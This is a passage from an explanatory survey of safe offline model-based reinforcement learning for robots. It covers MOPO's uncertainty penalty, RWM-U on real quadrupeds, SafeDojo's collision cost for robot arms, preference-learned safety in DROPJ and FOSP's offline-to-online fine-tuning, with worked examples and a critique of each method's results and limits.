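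One remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, as Dreamer 4 does, but the policy then can't improve much on what people did. MOPO instead lets the policy depart from the recorded behaviour and penalises it for doing so.

### Reward minus uncertainty

MOPO trains the policy in imagination on a reduced reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty about what action a does in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the lambda-return.) ActSafe's pessimistic cost uses a similar term, but adds it to the cost instead of subtracting it from the reward.

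In the robot's case, the numbers for one step might be as follows (they are invented):

| Action | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Reduced reward, λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | −4 |
| Drive slowly | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.2 |

With a small penalty, the robot still drives fast. Once λ is above 1, driving slowly scores higher. With λ = 10, the penalty exceeds the reward even for the familiar slow drive, so the robot stands still.

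Yu and colleagues prove that the penalized return in imagination is a lower bound on the real return if u is never smaller than the model's error and λ is large enough. Without the penalty, a policy's imagined return can exceed its real return because the model may, at any step, predict a better state than the robot would really reach. Under these conditions, the penalties at least cover the difference.

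The λ required by the proof can be very large, however. If rewards are at most r_max per step, the proof uses λ = γ r_max / (1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1. An error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities would then cancel almost all of the maximum reward for a step. In practice, the designer tunes λ and sets u to the largest standard deviation that any of several networks predicts for the next state and reward. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

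MOPO had the highest average score on six of 12 sets of recordings from simulated running and hopping robots. It did best when the recordings came from another agent's replay buffer, which contained varied behaviour. It was weaker on recordings from a single half-trained policy, perhaps because they contained too little variety. In the worst case, with a one-legged robot and recordings that were half expert behaviour, plain imitation scored 112 and MOPO scored 24, on a scale where an expert scores 100. The theorem implies that the learned policy should do about as well as whatever produced the recordings, so the guarantee doesn't seem to hold fully for the practical version.

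One task showed the benefit of going beyond the recorded behavior. A two-legged "cheetah" had to jump as high as possible while running, but the recordings contained only running. The best recorded episode would have earned 1,809 points under the new reward. MOPO earned 4,017 on average, and the best model-free method 1,070.

MOReL ends an imagined rollout when the networks disagree too much, instead of penalizing the disagreement. MOPO's softer penalty allows the policy to take a few risky steps if it then returns to familiar states. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts both methods in one framework, where designers can combine them.

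The main safety weakness of an uncertainty penalty is that it discourages what is unfamiliar rather than what is harmful. If the people in the recordings often raced past the vase and sometimes hit it, the model's predictions about racing past it would have little uncertainty. The penalty would not prevent collisions unless the reward or a separate cost counted them.

### RWM-U: an hour of careful walking

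Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) used the penalty with real robots in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*. Their model, RWM-U, extends the one in *Robotic World Model* but is meant to work without the online learning stage used in that paper.

The model has one recurrent network with five outputs, each of which predicts the next observation. The variance among the five mean predictions is u. This measures epistemic uncertainty more directly than MOPO's estimate, which also rises when the environment is random. PPO trains the policy on imagined rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, and the penalty applies at every step.

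When the model predicted the movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, its uncertainty rose with its actual error. The method depends on this relationship, but Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor shows that it can fail when the environment changes. The five outputs also share one memory, so a detail lost from that memory is missing from all of them.

The size of the penalty had much the same effect as in the example. When it was too small, the policy earned high rewards in imagination but was unreliable when tested. When it was too large, the robot often stood in place or made small, useless movements. A weight of 1.0 worked well, but Li and colleagues warn that other tasks may need a different one. A designer working offline can't easily find the right weight without trying policies out somewhere, and each trial on a robot deploys a new policy for the first time.

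They also compared several offline methods on three simulated tasks, using recordings from random, half-trained and expert policies and a mixture of these. Model-based methods without an uncertainty penalty could do well at reaching with an arm if the recordings were varied enough, but in the walking tasks they led to collisions and falls. The offline methods trained their policies without any interaction with the test environment, so all of the policies' accidents happened at deployment.

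The team recorded about an hour of real data on ANYmal D, or 180,000 steps. Software drew random speed commands for an existing walking controller to follow. Before sending each command, it predicted where the robot would end up, and drew a new one if that was outside a rectangular boundary. After a fixed number of failed draws, it sent the robot back towards the centre. An operator could also move the boundary with a joystick when the robot's position estimate drifted.

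This is a good way to collect data safely, but it requires a controller that can already walk. The recordings contained no falls or collisions, so if a model trains only on them, the policy's only warning of a fall is uncertainty in the model's predictions.

Li and colleagues found that training on the real recordings alone gave reasonable performance but not fully stable learning, partly because the recordings didn't show when the robot's feet or knees touched something, which the reward depends on. Adding simulated data, which contain this information, made the policies more robust, and they outperformed model-free policies trained online in simulation alone. The real ANYmal D and a Unitree G1 humanoid both walked using policies trained offline.

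### SafeDojo: simulated collisions and a real arm

*SafeDojo* (June 2026) adds what RWM-U lacks, a separate signal for harm. It trains vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The agent practises inside a video world model with 14 billion parameters:

1. The policy makes 16 attempts at a task from the same starting image, choosing eight actions at a time.
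2. The world model generates the video frames that should follow.
3. One network rates each frame for success. Another, the *safety head*, predicts for each of the eight actions how likely the robot is to touch an obstacle.
4. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.
5. If the average cost of the attempts is above 0.2, a Lagrange multiplier rises and collisions count for more in the next update.

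Step 4 makes short collisions count for more in the score. Suppose an attempt lasts 240 steps, and the safety head predicts contact with probability 1 in eight of them and 0 in the rest. The average over all steps would be 0.03, well under the limit, but the average of the highest 16 is 0.5.

SafeDojo's safety head needs examples of collisions, and these came from a simulator. For each group of four tasks, SafeDojo used 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of them with a collision. The only data from real robots were 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. SafeVLA, a model-free agent with a cost limit, went through 4,282 unsafe trajectories while learning one group of tasks, nearly six times as many as the 750 in SafeDojo's recorded data.

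In simulation, with obstacles placed as in training, SafeDojo completed 53 per cent of attempts without a collision, compared with 45 per cent for SafeVLA and 39 per cent for the imitation policy that both started from. With obstacles in new positions, SafeDojo and SafeVLA both achieved just under 50 per cent. Averaged over the 16 tasks with familiar obstacle positions, SafeDojo's robot still hit something in 27 per cent of attempts.

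In one task, the selected policy had a predicted cost of 0.10 in imagination, half the limit, yet it collided in 28 per cent of its test attempts. The two numbers measure different things, since any touch, however short, counts as a collision. According to the paper, staying under the predicted limit doesn't establish that the policy meets a cost limit when deployed.

The results on real Franka arms were better. The team put a box in the robot's path in five tasks, such as moving a bowl to a plate, and gave each method ten attempts per task.

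| Method | Completed, out of 50 | Completed without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10 | 5 |
| AEGIS, a filter on actions | 9 | 8 |
| SafeVLA, model-free with a cost limit | 20 | 18 |
| *WoVR*, world model without a cost | 33 | 11 |
| *SafeDojo* | 38 | 35 |

The comparison with *WoVR* is the most informative because both methods train in a learned simulator and became fairly good at the tasks, but only SafeDojo uses a cost. Two thirds of *WoVR*'s successful attempts touched the box, compared with 3 of SafeDojo's 38. Some of the difference may be because SafeDojo trained a separate policy for each task, while *WoVR* trained one for each group of tasks. Fifty attempts is also a small sample, and the success rates don't show how many of SafeDojo's 12 unfinished attempts hit the box.

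Still, this is good evidence that a real arm can learn to avoid an obstacle from simulated collisions. It covers one kind of harm, which is easy to simulate and label. The labels record only whether contact occurred, so brushing against the box counts the same as striking it hard.

### What "zero violations in training" leaves out

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, July 2026) presents DROPJ, a method that learns both the reward and the cost from a person's judgements instead of relying on hand-written ones. The "real world" in the paper's experiments is Car Racing, a simple video game in which leaving the road for the grass counts as unsafe.

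DROPJ first trains a world model, similar to Ha and Schmidhuber's, on recordings of the game. A person then plays inside the learned simulator for about five minutes and is free to drive onto the grass. The method cuts short clips from this play and shows them in pairs to the person, who says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better. If only one clip is unsafe, that is the *justification* for preferring the other.

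The answers become labels for a reward model. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it gives to the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

p = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

When both clips are safe and the first is better, the label is 0.75. The reward model fits this exactly when R₁ − R₂ = ln 3, or about 1.1. When only the first is safe, the label is 1, which no finite difference can match, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. Safety therefore gets more weight than speed, but it isn't a hard limit. The agent plans by adding up these rewards, so enough progress along the road can in principle outweigh some predicted driving on grass.

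Kazantzidis and colleagues compared this with DRQV2, a model-free agent that trained in the game itself and spent about 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best score. DROPJ and the other methods that learned inside the simulator had "zero unsafe states" in training. But DRQV2's reward was 10 points for each new piece of track and −1 for going onto the grass, which did little to discourage driving there. An agent with a cost limit might have spent less time on the grass.

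More importantly, the count of zero unsafe steps leaves out the recordings. The researchers made these by playing the game 600 times, mostly safely but sometimes driving off the road on purpose so that the world model could learn what that looks like. At 1,000 steps per game, the recordings contain 600,000 steps. If more than about 8 per cent of those were on the grass, the recordings would contain more unsafe steps than DRQV2's whole training run. For physical robots, the paper suggests using past failures or controlled accidents, such as letting a vehicle roll gently into foam barriers or a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain. This is sensible for dropped cups, but much harder to do for collisions with people.

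Having no safety violations during training doesn't predict how safely an agent behaves afterwards. All the methods that learned in the simulator had none, but they drove differently in the real game. Those that learned from preferences alone went onto the grass significantly more often than DROPJ, which also learned from justifications and slowed down for turns. The justifications therefore made the agent safer when deployed, although they made no difference to the number of violations in training. In a repeat with a second person's judgements, DROPJ stayed off the grass in all ten test drives and scored about 2,100, compared with DRQV2's 2,800.

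DROPJ was also less safe in a harder version of the task with potholes and other cars, where its agents still had collisions. Giving grass a higher priority made them hit the other obstacles more often. The method tolerated many wrong human answers about which safe clip was better, but failed when about 15 per cent of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong.

After training, the agent was tested on altered versions of the game. It coped with a wider road, and with a new colour for either the road or the grass. When both colours changed, it drove much worse, probably because it had learned to recognise the road as grey and the grass as green. Offline training does not reveal such a dependence, so developers have to think of possible changes and test them before deploying the robot.

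### Fine-tuning after offline training

Another approach, which assumes that the recordings will be incomplete, is for the agent to learn as much as it can offline and then continue with a limited amount of online interaction. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the agent switches to an ordinary online algorithm, it often performs worse at first and breaks safety constraints, because the new situations differ from the recorded ones. If it keeps its offline algorithm, the agent can learn less because that algorithm is cautious.

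FOSP builds on SafeDreamer, so it has a Dreamer-type world model with a cost predictor. Its offline policy learns largely by imitating the recorded actions, but gives some of them more weight than others:

w = (1 − u) · exp(β₁ Aʳ) + u · exp(−β₂ Aᶜ)

In this formula, u is the probability that the current policy will break a constraint at some point from this state onward, not a measure of uncertainty. Aʳ and Aᶜ measure how much more reward and cost the action brings than the policy's average, and β₁ and β₂ are fixed settings.

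For example, suppose both settings are 1, and the recordings contain a bold action with Aʳ = Aᶜ = 1 and a careful one with Aʳ = Aᶜ = −1. When a violation is unlikely (u = 0.1), the bold action has a weight of 2.48 and the careful one 0.60. When a violation is likely (u = 0.9), the weights are swapped. The policy thus seeks reward when it is safe to do so and moves away from danger when it isn't.

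For the online phase, FOSP freezes this policy and trains a second one beside it. At each step both propose an action, and the agent chooses between them at random, with probabilities that depend on their estimated values Q:

P(old policy) = exp(Q_old/α) / (exp(Q_old/α) + exp(Q_new/α))

With Q_old = 2, Q_new = 1 and α = 0.5, the agent takes the old policy's action 88 per cent of the time. The new policy acts more often as it improves. This makes the switch gradual, but it isn't a safety filter, since the agent still takes the lower-valued action in the other 12 per cent of cases. The Q-values also come from a critic trained on the recordings, so they can be wrong in the new situations that make fine-tuning necessary. SOOPER's rule is stricter because it switches to the old policy whenever the predicted total cost would exceed the limit.

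Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on five camera-based tasks in simulation, with 1 million steps of offline training and 500,000 of online fine-tuning, and report almost no safety violations in either phase. They also fine-tuned it on a real Franka arm, which had to plan its movements around safety regions it hadn't met in training, and report that a few trials were enough. The fine-tuning in simulation was much longer, since 500,000 steps would take about seven hours at the pace of the quadruped in *DayDreamer*. A few trials are therefore probably enough only when the new situation is close to the recorded ones.

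### The interaction each method still needs

None of these methods avoids the real environment entirely. They differ in who acts there, and when.

| Method | Where the recordings come from | Learning in the test environment after that | Tested on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO (Yu and colleagues) | Simulated policies, from random to expert | None | No |
| RWM-U (Li and colleagues) | Simulation, and an hour of real walking with an existing controller | None | Quadruped and humanoid |
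| *SafeDojo* | Simulated attempts, half with collisions, and 50 safe real demonstrations per task | None | Arms, 50 attempts |
| DROPJ (Kazantzidis and colleagues) | People playing 600 to 800 games, some of it deliberately unsafe | None, but about an hour of human answers in the simplest version | No |
| FOSP (Cao and colleagues) | A fixed dataset | 500,000 steps in simulation, a few trials on the real arm | Arm |

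RWM-U and SafeDojo needed the smallest amount of risky interaction with real hardware, because a simulator supplied what the careful recordings lacked. They suit walking and avoiding boxes, which existing simulators handle fairly well. Examples of harms that nobody can simulate have to come from the real world, where either people stage them or an agent causes them.

FOSP is the only one of the five that includes a way to keep learning after deployment, but this means that a changing policy acts on the real machine. For small changes in the environment, Kazantzidis and colleagues propose that people add a few new recordings and judgements, then rerun the whole offline procedure. The robot then adapts more slowly, but people decide how to collect the new data.
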